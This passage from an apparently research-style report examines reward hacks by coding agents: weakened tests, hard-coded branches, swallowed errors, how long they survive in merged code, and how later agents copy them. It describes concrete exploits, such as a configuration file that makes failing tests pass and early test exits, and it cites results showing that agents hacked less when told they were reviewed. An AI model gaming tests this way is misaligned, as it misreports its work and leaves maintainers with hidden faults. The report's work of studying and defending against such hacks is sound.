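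Merged code might be harder to judge than the benchmark's sessions. The models in the benchmark were given the whole conversation between user and agent, which a repository seldom preserves. They also tended to classify a hack as acceptable when the user had accepted the result, and a merged pull request is one that someone has accepted. The models dated from January 2026 or earlier, though, and newer ones may do better. They were also much better at identifying the type of hack when it involved tests than when it depended on the wider context, so counting weakened tests may be the easiest place to start.

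### From 1,000 pull requests to eight surviving hacks

The number of hacks that remain in a codebase depends on how many agents make, how many of those people merge, and how many of the merged ones later work leaves in place. With invented figures, suppose that agents open 1,000 pull requests and 2% contain a hack. Maintainers merge half of those, and 80% of the merged hacks are still there six months later:

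1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8.

All three inputs are illustrative, not measured. The next table varies one at a time, over ranges that are also illustrative, and holds the other two fixed.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Hacks left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a hack | 2% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.4 to 40 |
| Hacks merged | 50% | 30% to 90% | 4.8 to 14.4 |
| Merged hacks still present | 80% | 20% to 100% | 2 to 10 |

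The first input is the least known, because the widely varying rates from controlled tests can't stand in for a rate in ordinary work.

Researchers know more about how often maintainers merge agents' pull requests in general, but not about how often they merge hacks. Banik and colleagues found that maintainers merged 72.6% of the agent pull requests whose tests had only weak oracles and 59.7% of those with the strongest. But the pull requests with strong tests were larger and came from more popular projects, and after adjustment for such differences their odds of merging were 1.28 times higher. A pull request with a hidden hack might be merged as often as any other that passes its tests, while one with an obvious hack would presumably be merged less often.

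Liu and colleagues tracked ordinary faults and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. A hack could well last longer, since the tests that should expose it are passing. Measuring this will require following hacks that maintainers merged. Hacks that get past a reviewer are likely to be harder to see, so they may also be harder for anyone to find later.

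## How long merged agent code lasts and what it costs its human maintainers

Developers change a lot of code for reasons other than fixing faults, so a weakened test or special case left by an agent can disappear because someone finds it or because later work happens to replace it. Until then, it can take up maintainers' time in ways that depend on the kind of edit the agent made.

### What a maintainer runs into

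Suppose an agent made the online shop's discount test pass by changing the expected total for an order of 150 from 135 to 150. It left the discount threshold at 200, when it should have been 100, and the shop merged the change. Months later a customer complains about a missing discount, and a maintainer corrects the threshold to 100. The test now fails because it still expects 150, and it would pass again if the maintainer restored the wrong threshold.

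A maintainer who knows the pricing rule will correct the test as well. Anyone else has reason to doubt the repair, because the old code passed the test. They have to find the pricing policy or search the file's history for the commit that changed 135 to 150. If the project requires passing tests, they can't merge the repair until they have settled the question. A maintainer in a hurry might conclude that the customer was mistaken.

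Suppose instead that the agent left the test alone and added a branch that returns 135 for an order of 150. The shop later raises its discount from 10% to 20%. A developer updates the rate in the function and changes the expected total in the test to 120. The test fails because the function still returns 135. The cause is obvious in a six-line function, but in a large system the branch might be several files away from the rate. The developer then has to work out why the new rate applies to an order of 250 but not to this one.

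Removing the branch exposes the original fault. The order of 150 now costs 150 because the threshold is still 200, so a developer who came to change a percentage also has to fix a much older mistake. The failing test at least gave a warning. If the developer had forgotten to update the test, it would have kept passing, and customers with an order of 150 would have paid 15 too much.

A suppressed error can appear far from its cause. If the shop charges nothing for an unlisted lamp, the first person to notice may be a bookkeeper who finds that lamp sales brought in no money. The bookkeeper might suspect a promotion or the payment system before anyone thinks of the price list, because the program didn't record the missing price. Fixing the function doesn't correct the orders already in the database, so someone also has to find those and decide what to do about them.

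*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure of this type in a personal assistant built on language models. Its evening digest failed two days in a row with a generic "bad gateway" error. Daytime jobs had used up the free quota at a backup model provider, and the provider's response included that explanation. The first program to receive the response wrapped it in a general error, the next never read the details, and the last kept only a code and a short phrase. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the operator's alert contained nothing about a quota.

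Skipped and deleted tests create no extra work for a maintainer until the code they used to check breaks. The maintainer then has to fix the fault and deal with any problems it caused while it went unnoticed.

### Following code after it is merged

Nobody appears to have tracked known reward hacks through later maintenance. The available studies follow agent code in general, most of which presumably contains no hack, so their figures can't be used to estimate how long hacks last or how much work they create for maintainers. The studies do measure how quickly people change agent code and how often those changes are repairs.

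*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line that a later commit changed or removed, it classified the commit's purpose. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that repaired earlier ones.

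The two studies of individual lines report hazard ratios, which compare how fast agent lines and human lines change, counting only lines that nobody has changed yet. If 10 of every 1,000 untouched human lines change in a week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means 15 of every 1,000 untouched agent lines do. A ratio below 1 means agent lines change more slowly.

This method, called survival analysis, accounts for how long each line has had to change, which simple percentages don't. When Xia and Miller allowed for age and compared lines within the same project, they found no durability advantage for agent code. In their raw data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged at the end, but the agent lines were newer on average, and some projects rewrite their code faster than others.

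| What the researchers counted | Agent code compared with human code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed for any reason | Hazard ratio 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) | Xia and Miller |
| Lines changed by corrective maintenance | Hazard ratio 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08) | Xia and Miller |
| Lines changed for any reason, with equal weight for each pull request | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | Rahman and colleagues |
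| Lines changed for any reason, with equal weight for each line | Hazard ratio 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) | Rahman and colleagues |
| Bug fixes as a share of the commits that changed the code | 35.6% against 32.5% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% against 2.3%; odds ratio 1.62 (1.10 to 2.39) | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

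Neither study that tracked lines of code found evidence that people soon throw agent code away. Rahman and colleagues found that it lasted longer than human code when they gave every pull request equal weight. To show why weighting matters, they describe a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. Equal weights better describe a typical contribution, while counting lines better reflects how much code people rewrote.

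### More repairs, or only the usual number?

The 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance is the clearest sign that agent code makes extra work for maintainers, though the confidence interval runs from 2% to 108%. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Total maintenance was similar partly because agent lines were less likely to change in routine work, such as reformatting or preparing a release.

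Rahman and colleagues found little evidence that agent code needs extra repairs. Bug fixes made up only a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agent code than of those that changed human code, and agent code changed no sooner. Differences in the work studied may explain some of the disagreement with Xia and Miller. The pull requests in *Will It Survive?* date from before August 2025 and came mostly from Copilot, Codex and Devin, while Xia and Miller included commits up to May 2026.

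Sorting changes by purpose is also error-prone. Rahman and colleagues looked for keywords in commit messages. Searching for "auth" anywhere in a word would have matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add, and put 29.7% of the changes to agent code under testing and security instead of 3.9%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Rahman paper as finding that agent and human code are changed for different purposes, but in the current version the mix of purposes is almost the same for both.

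Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter test of repair. They first looked for later pull requests that were labeled as fixes and edited one of the same files, and found one within 30 days for 22.9% of merged agent pull requests. Many of these were unrelated to the earlier change. After checking a sample by hand and the rest with a language model, they confirmed a fix for 4.5%. The table's 3.7% covers a shorter period for which they could compare agents with people. Half of the fixes arrived within a week of the merge.

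Together with Xia and Miller's results, this makes it more likely than not that agent code needs somewhat more repair than human code. But both studies count only the faults that somebody found. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that code may stay unchanged "because its defects have not been found yet". They take the similar share of bug fixes as a sign that this wasn't happening, at least during their study. That check would reveal faults that surface late, but not faults that nobody has discovered, including successful hacks.

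The methods could also miss some of the damage from hacks that people discovered. When a maintainer corrects the shop's threshold, a study that tracks lines counts the fix as a repair to human code, because a person typed the 200. If the agent deleted the discount test, it added no line to track. If a bookkeeper's complaint about free lamps leads someone to patch the accounting code, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would not link that repair to the agent's pull request, because it doesn't change the file containing the price function.

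### Who makes the repairs

Agents do much of the repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent had made the faulty change, the same agent opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes and people opened 27.4%. People repaired 89.1% of the faulty changes that people had made. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, not a session that remembers the earlier work.

Xia and Miller attribute a larger role to people, who made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in their count. They followed the code for up to a year instead of 30 days, and counted commits as well as pull requests. They identified agents by the names and signatures in commits, so some of the repairs they counted as human may have had unrecorded help from an agent.

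Neither figure measures human effort very well. A person may still have to notice the fault, describe it to the agent and check the repair. In the shop, working out whether the test or the threshold was wrong would take far longer than typing the correction. An agent can type it, but someone has to tell the agent the correct pricing rule.

Xia and Miller also asked whether the work grows as agents write more of a project. They compared the share of code that agents had written by the end of one month with the share of corrective commits in the next. An extra 10 percentage points of agent code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective. For commits by people alone, the odds were about 8.6% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, an 8% rise in the odds would raise that to about 21.3%.

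This association doesn't show that the agent code caused the repairs. A project adding features quickly may use agents more and also have more bugs, whoever writes the code. The model gave each project its own baseline and adjusted for the number of commits. However, the paper does not list calendar month among its controls, and agent use was growing during the period.

Merging without review may also matter. Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for each project, which they call the agent maintenance burden. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests, from humans as well as agents, that a project merged without review. It covers changes of every kind, so the result doesn't mean 6% more bug fixes.

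The result is plausible, since reviewers catch some faults before they enter the code, but it only just reached statistical significance. The six project characteristics in the model together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller add that weaker testing was also associated with a higher burden, but their published estimate seems to show the reverse. Projects where tests made up more of the changed files had a higher burden, though the difference was not statistically significant.

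### Problems that stay and slow later work

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could follow in AI code survived, a figure that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues repeat. There is no comparable figure for human-written code, so this one can't show whether problems in AI code last unusually long.

The figure also mixes issues of all ages, so it isn't a survival rate over a fixed time. Among issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still present, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If issues disappeared at a steady rate, far fewer of the older ones would remain. The similar shares suggest that most issues disappear early and the rest tend to stay, although the older issues also came from earlier versions of the tools and perhaps from different projects.

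An issue may have disappeared because somebody deleted the code around it rather than because anyone repaired it. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, the tracking also missed about a fifth of the issues that were still there.

The most common issue in the study was code that catches errors too broadly, with 41,374 cases. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a passage that ignored any error while loading a saved file, and somebody corrected it within hours. In the web-scraping program Firecrawl, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line, and this wasn't fixed for 42 days. So a fault that hides errors doesn't always last longer than one that causes them, perhaps because nobody notices a crash until someone runs the code.

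Code can also become harder to maintain without containing any particular fault. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects (807 in later papers) that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with changes over the same period in 1,380 similar projects that had not. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general slowdown in open-source work.

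In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from a code-checking tool rose by about 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Both increases lasted. A second statistical model linked higher warnings and complexity to fewer added lines in later months, which suggests that the projects lost some of their early speed because of the code they had produced.

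The comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after, but it has limits. The researchers dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file appeared and could not see how much anyone used the editor afterwards. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. Warnings and complexity are also poor measures of hacks, since changing the expected total from 135 to 150 would raise neither.

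Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a more direct comparison of code from agents and people. The paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the results exist. Agents will attempt issues that developers resolved before 2021, and the team will compare the two sets of solutions using measures of maintainability. They expect problems to build up faster across releases in the agents' versions. The study will measure properties of the code, so it will not show how many hours maintainers spend on it.

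### Studies that found no harm

The best evidence that AI assistance need not burden later developers comes from *Echoes of AI* (2025), a preregistered controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues. Developers first produced solutions to a programming task, some of them with AI assistants. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend those solutions without AI.

The new developers were not clearly faster or slower with the AI-assisted code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly on an automated score. One analysis suggested slightly better quality when the original author regularly used AI. Random assignment makes this a fairer test than comparing existing projects, where teams that use AI may differ from other teams in other ways.

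The experiment differed from the situation in the shop, though, because its developers stayed involved in writing the code with an assistant, whereas a project may merge an agent's pull request after little or no review. The researchers also didn't plant false tests or special cases to measure the extra work they would cause the next developer. The result is good evidence that AI-assisted code isn't generally harder to maintain, but it doesn't show how much extra work a particular hack would cause.

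He and colleagues report that fixes after merging stayed flat at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests. This is also somewhat reassuring, because fixes should have risen if agent code had been breaking often and visibly. But fixes, like reverts, depend on someone noticing the fault.

### Sixty-seven checks that tested nothing

The assistant that Wu describes had 4,286 unit tests and, by the end of the study, 827 further checks on its rules and settings. Each further check contained a short piece of code for a program to run. In 67 of them, about one in twelve, the code was in a field with a different name from the one the program read. The program therefore ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass without testing anything.

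According to Wu, this went on "for months". That can mean at most about three months of regular use, because the assistant had been in continuous use only since early March 2026 and the study ended on 11 June. The developers discovered the fault when they added a new check, deliberately broke what it was supposed to protect, and saw that the check still passed.

Wu attributes the empty checks to the mismatched field names. The account contains no evidence of a reward hack, or that anyone emptied the checks to get a pass. Claude helped build the system, but Wu does not say who introduced the mismatch. The case is still relevant because the effect was the same as if an agent had removed the assertions from 67 tests. The operator saw passing checks and had no reason to look for rules that were no longer tested.

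Wu doesn't report any damage from the empty checks themselves. The 22 incidents that Wu documented in full from the same system give a better idea of the burden on maintainers. In each, something failed while every automatic indicator stayed normal. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and noticing them took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output and finding something odd.

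In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking access to the disk and also blocked the tools the developers used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the developers' software recorded as normal. The developers ruled out six explanations over several weeks before they found the cause in the operating system's log. An agent's code can mislead people in the same way if it returns an empty list or a price of zero instead of an error.

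These figures come from one person's account, drafted with Claude's help, of one small system. The study includes only silent failures, so it leaves out those that tests caught and makes tests look weaker than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, some of which might have stayed silent longer than any in the study.

### Whether hacks outlast ordinary faults

The main reason to expect hacks to last is that the tests that should expose them pass. People notice a fault at once when it makes a test fail, and the early fixes in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that people find many other faults quickly too.

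Weakened tests are also likely to last longer than other code. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in test files changed at about 0.73 times the rate of other lines, regardless of who wrote them. A maintainer who fixes the underlying fault may even undo the fix when the altered test fails.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the difference is large. The low test coverage that Dipongkor and colleagues found in Python suggests that many ordinary faults have no test to expose them either. A hack might even be found sooner than a fault in untested code, because developers often write tests for the features that matter most to users, and a customer who overpays, for example, will complain even if the tests pass.

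Some hacks also break when the software changes, as the branch for an order of 150 did when the shop raised its discount. Others disappear by accident, as when a developer rewrites the discount function from the pricing policy, which would remove the special case without the developer knowing it was there. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28% of the agent-written lines studied in *Will It Survive?*, with each pull request weighted equally.

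How long these edits last probably depends on their type. A special case or a made-up price produces wrong results that a user may notice. A weakened test does no visible damage by itself, and it may go on accepting the wrong answer for years if someone corrects the code it covers without running the test. Weakened tests therefore seem the most likely to outlast ordinary faults, but this is only an inference from how they work.

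Researchers could compare how long hacks and ordinary faults last by pairing each confirmed hack with an ordinary fault of about the same age from the same project, and recording how long each one stays in the code. The ordinary faults would have to be ones that the tests also missed, because including faults that a failing test exposed on the first day would make the hacks seem to last longer.

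## How later coding agents inherit and copy what is already there

Agents make many of the repairs to agent-written code, so the next contributor to work on a surviving hack is often another agent. It has to judge a test, a special case or a swallowed error from the files alone. It may leave a weakened test unchanged because it passes. It may also copy a bad pattern into new code, or build new features on a shortcut from an earlier episode.

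### Tests that pass get no attention

In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents handle tests that need work but don't fail. They took 314 commits from ten Java projects in which developers had changed the program and its tests together, then restored the old tests but kept the new program. The agent had to find and update the tests that no longer suited the new program. The researchers judged its updates against the developers' edits to the tests.

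Some of the old tests failed on the new program. Others were stale, meaning they still passed but no longer checked the changed behaviour. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, one commit changed how it indents its output. One test removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it couldn't detect the change. The developer rewrote the test to compare the formatted output directly.

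Seven combinations of agent and model had an average F1 score of 59.9% for identifying failing tests that needed editing and 35.8% for identifying stale ones. The agents found about 68% of the failing tests and 42% of the stale ones. A simple program that flagged every test calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, but fewer than 2% of its flags were correct.

The agents had more help than they would get in ordinary work, because their instructions warned that the tests might be out of date and that passing them was not enough if they barely checked the new behaviour. An agent asked to add gift wrapping to the online shop gets no such warning about the discount test. But the scoring was strict, since an agent lost marks for editing different tests from the ones the developer edited, even when its choice was reasonable. The models date from early 2026 or before, and Milanese and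 colleagues point out that nobody has yet established how well agents maintain tests in real projects.

Agents probably overlook weakened tests, like stale ones, because neither kind fails. They can do better once they are working on the right test. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), the best agents updated tests successfully in about 74% of tasks, meaning the updated tests passed on the new code and failed on the old. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but together they suggest that agents find it easier to write a useful test than to notice that an existing one is no longer useful.

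Agents show a similar weakness with faults in the program itself. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first, a median of 88 days later. In one pair, a contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, which is a separate set of installed packages. The new method looked for a marker file that one popular package manager doesn't create, so pytest started collecting test files from installed packages.

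Eleven models attempted the first task in each pair without being told about the defect. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. When they were given a description of the defect, their average success rate was 91.2%.

Those agents risked creating a defect rather than inheriting one. Patel and colleagues cite two benchmarks that test something closer to inheritance, Active-SWE and SWE-Sweep, in which agents must find and fix bugs in a repository without a bug report. The best success rates were 20.0% and 9.5%. An agent could therefore probably repair most leftover special cases if someone pointed them out, but it is much less likely to find them by itself.

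A test with a false expected value causes a different problem, because it fails when an agent does the right thing. An agent that corrects the shop's discount threshold may respond to the new failure by undoing the correction. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed the tests on most of the SWE-bench tasks with a false expected value, even though the task descriptions gave the correct behaviour. An agent working on the shop's code might do worse, because the repository may not state the pricing rule.

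Agents can also inherit a check that runs nothing. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) compares agents' work under outdated and corrected repository instructions. In one case, the outdated instructions gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. In 64 of 80 runs with those instructions, the agent made at least one empty test run. The agents had shortened the command's output in a way that made the shell report success, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged none of the empty test runs as errors. With the model Sonnet, the first check on a fix was an empty test run in 19 of 40 runs under the outdated instructions and in none of 40 under the corrected ones.

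The agents still fixed the bug, though it took extra steps, and across the study they recovered from 130 of 133 encounters with outdated guidance. This is encouraging, but these agents still had real tests to run. If an earlier agent had removed the assertions from those tests, finding the right command would not have helped.

### Copying the code next door

Agents read existing code to learn a project's conventions, and they can copy its faults too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same task in versions of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was.

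In their first experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that held up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on the others, and the prompt didn't mention them. In one version of the repository, the finished applications were secure. In another, they contained vulnerabilities of kinds that could also arise in the new application. A third, neutral version had no other applications. The researchers ran 96 tasks three times each with three models and counted how many new applications both worked and withstood a set of attacks.

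Compared with the neutral version, insecure neighbours lowered this share by an average of 3.4 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, which was more than half of the 7.8-point difference between secure and insecure neighbours. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, at 12.5 points.

The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Each project had once contained a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The researchers removed the code around the error and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

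Here the surrounding code mattered far more. The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower in the insecure version, averaging 35.4 points lower across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The experiment had no neutral version, because the agent needed the surrounding code to do the task, so it can't show how much of the difference came from bad examples lowering the share and how much from good examples raising it. The researchers also chose tasks with closely similar code elsewhere, which made copying easier than in ordinary work, where many tasks have no similar code to copy.

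Agents mainly copied what applied to the task. When the neighbouring applications had vulnerabilities that couldn't occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent. This is evidence against the idea that a carelessly written codebase makes agents careless in general.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the difference in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web tasks, the warning returned Opus 5 to its neutral score but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the style instruction, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of separating good examples from bad.

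The agents often made mistakes they were able to recognize. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable solutions, the models identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they attributed it to following similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards may not reflect the true cause, but these agree with the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an unprompted warning about the bug in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

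This is strong evidence that agents copy faults from existing code, but the faults were security vulnerabilities, not leftover test edits. Some kinds of hack probably spread more easily than others. An agent writing a function to look up shipping weights could easily follow the pattern of the shop's price function, which returns zero for an unlisted item. The branch that returns 135 for an order of 150 has no obvious use elsewhere, although an agent struggling with another failing test might hard-code a result in the same way.

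### Hacks that pass between agents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University studied how reward hacks themselves spread. They first trained small open models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing tests. The models had also learned from synthetic documents how the test software worked, and they began to exploit it. One model mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes. Another mostly ended the test run early and signalled success.

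The researchers then showed other models passing submissions from these source agents, presented as a teammate's work on different problems. They counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the ordinary tests, and failed a stricter check that the exploit couldn't bypass. The table gives results for the configuration-file hack. The first two columns come from runs with three example submissions. The last comes from runs in which the source agent wrote a plan for the target model to carry out and revised it after seeing the results.

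| Target model | Hacks among first attempts | Hacked after a first attempt failed | Problems with a hack when the source agent planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 58.4% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 66.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 14.5% | Not tested |

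The columns aren't directly comparable, because the middle one covers only problems where the first attempt failed. But they show how much a model's rate of copying depends on the situation. Claude Opus 5 copied the hack far less often than Opus 4.7 on the first attempt, but more often after a failed attempt. GPT-5.5 almost never copied it on the first attempt, but then copied it in about one in seven of the problems where that attempt had failed.

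Most of the open models rarely copied the hack from examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be both able and willing to use an exploit, so a low rate may reflect lack of skill. The configuration-file hack spread more than the early exit, which they attribute to its resemblance to ordinary test infrastructure. In the planning experiment, hacks almost disappeared when an honest planner replaced the source agent, so the hacks had come from the source agent.

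Hacks also spread through a shared memory in which agents recorded their submissions and results. In another experiment, the researchers passed submissions along a chain of agents, so that only the first agent saw work from the original source. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually displaced the hacks. On problems that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit hack became more common from one agent to the next, and code comments defending it became more frequent and more persuasive.

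Hu and colleagues give a condition for a rare hack to spread. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing submissions are hacks, and each new agent sees k of them at random. The chance that it sees one hack is then about kx. If it copies that hack with probability θ, it produces a hack in about kxθ of its attempts. Let u be the share of attempts that succeed when the agent has seen no hack. The fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing submissions is then about

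kxθ / u = Rx, where R = kθ / u.

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and copies a hack 10% of the time. On easy problems, where 80% of attempts succeed, R is about 0.6 and the hack becomes rarer. On hard problems, where 20% succeed, R is 2.5 and it spreads.

The formula assumes that agents never invent their own hacks. In ordinary work they sometimes do, so new hacks would keep appearing even when R is below 1. A repository also differs from a random sample of submissions, because agents look for files related to their task and maintainers can remove bad files.

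Like the vulnerability study, these experiments didn't use test edits left behind in a repository. The target agents saw the hacks as examples of successful work, which probably encouraged copying more than an old file would. On the other hand, a configuration file that hides failures would not need to be copied, because once in a repository it would affect every later agent's tests automatically.

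### Building on one's own shortcuts

In ordinary development, each change inherits the design of the last. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by having an agent write a small program and then extend it several times. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add other languages, more complex searches and automatic corrections. If the first version assumes throughout that every file is Python, the agent has to restructure the program at the next stage or work around the assumption.

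Each stage, or checkpoint, starts a new session with only the files from the previous one. The agent never sees the benchmark's tests, so it can't edit them or fit its code to them. The benchmark therefore measures the effects of poor design, not of reward hacks.

The main measure is structural erosion, which tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f gets a weight:

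mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points plus one, and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, which has a mass of 120, and ten functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each, which have a mass of 12 each. The first function has half of the total mass, so the program's erosion is 0.5. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

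The first version of the paper, from March 2026, had 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. Erosion rose in 80% of runs and verbosity in 89.8%, while code in 20 human-maintained repositories stayed flat. The current version has 36 problems, 196 checkpoints and a much larger comparison group of 473 repositories. It gives lower figures for agents and shows that human code erodes too, though more slowly:

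| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The per-step comparison is loose because a step is a whole new feature for the agents but the interval between two sampled commits for the human projects. The agents also started from nothing, and a tiny program may grow more complicated with its first few features no matter who writes it.

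Individual runs show how agents extend a poor design. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled each of seven options with its own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a shared function. Across all runs, duplicated code nearly doubled, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed.

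None of this proves that the early shortcuts caused the later decline. An agent that writes equally poor code at every stage, whatever it inherits, could produce the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to replace the agent's code with a well-designed version halfway through and see whether its next additions were better.

Asking for better code helped, but mostly at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with, but the other two models' code still got worse over the run. The share of checkpoints at which the programs passed all the tests also fell, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The prompt didn't ask agents to set aside time for cleaning up old code, which might work better.

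Newer models don't yet show a clear improvement. On the benchmark's leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, GPT-6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.158 at high effort, below the human average in the paper. But its erosion is 0.559 at high effort and 0.701 at medium, and Claude Opus 5.5's is 0.700, all higher than the 0.49 the paper reported for the older GPT-5.5. These runs used different versions of the agents' software, and the scores are averages that don't show whether a program got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

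### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have put weakened tests and special-cased code in a repository and compared how later agents work there with how they work in a clean copy. Existing studies provide most of the method for such an experiment. Sun and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the surrounding code, and *When Instruction Files Go Stale* did much the same with written instructions.

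The researchers could start with a working project that has good tests and a written specification. In a second copy, they would plant the kinds of hacks that agents have produced, such as a false expected value, a branch for one tested input and a made-up price. A third copy would have ordinary bugs with the same effects on users but no altered tests or special branches. If agents did equally badly in the second and third copies, the damage would come from the faults rather than from how the hacks conceal them.

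Agents would then receive the same tasks in each copy. Some tasks should be unrelated to the planted code, to show whether agents hack more in a repository where others have hacked before. Others should build on that code, such as adding a members' discount to the shop. A few should require a correct repair that makes a false test fail, to show whether an agent defends the repair or abandons it.

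Hidden tests would check whether the new work is correct. People would also have to read the changes to count new hacks and record whether the agent noticed the planted ones and then repaired, reported or copied them. If agents hacked in 5% of runs on the clean copy and 10% on the copy with planted hacks, the researchers would need about 430 runs on each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

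A single round would measure inheritance but not accumulation. To measure accumulation, the researchers would have to merge each agent's work and give the result to a fresh agent, for perhaps ten or twenty tasks in a row. Some of these sequences would also need a reviewer who can reject changes, because even modest review might eliminate a hack that spreads when everything is merged.

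## Safeguards that stop or expose these changes

A project can add safeguards against hacks before the agent edits anything, when someone proposes to merge the work, or after the code is in use. Human review is the usual safeguard at the merge, but nobody knows what share of hacks it catches, so projects have reason to add others that don't depend on a reviewer noticing the edit.

### Clear instructions

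Adding a single sentence to an agent's instructions can make a large difference. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one test that had a wrong expected value. The agent worked on the full set several times, with a different sentence added to its instructions each time.

| Added sentence | Problems with a hack, out of 60 |
|---|---|
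| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the whole session to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

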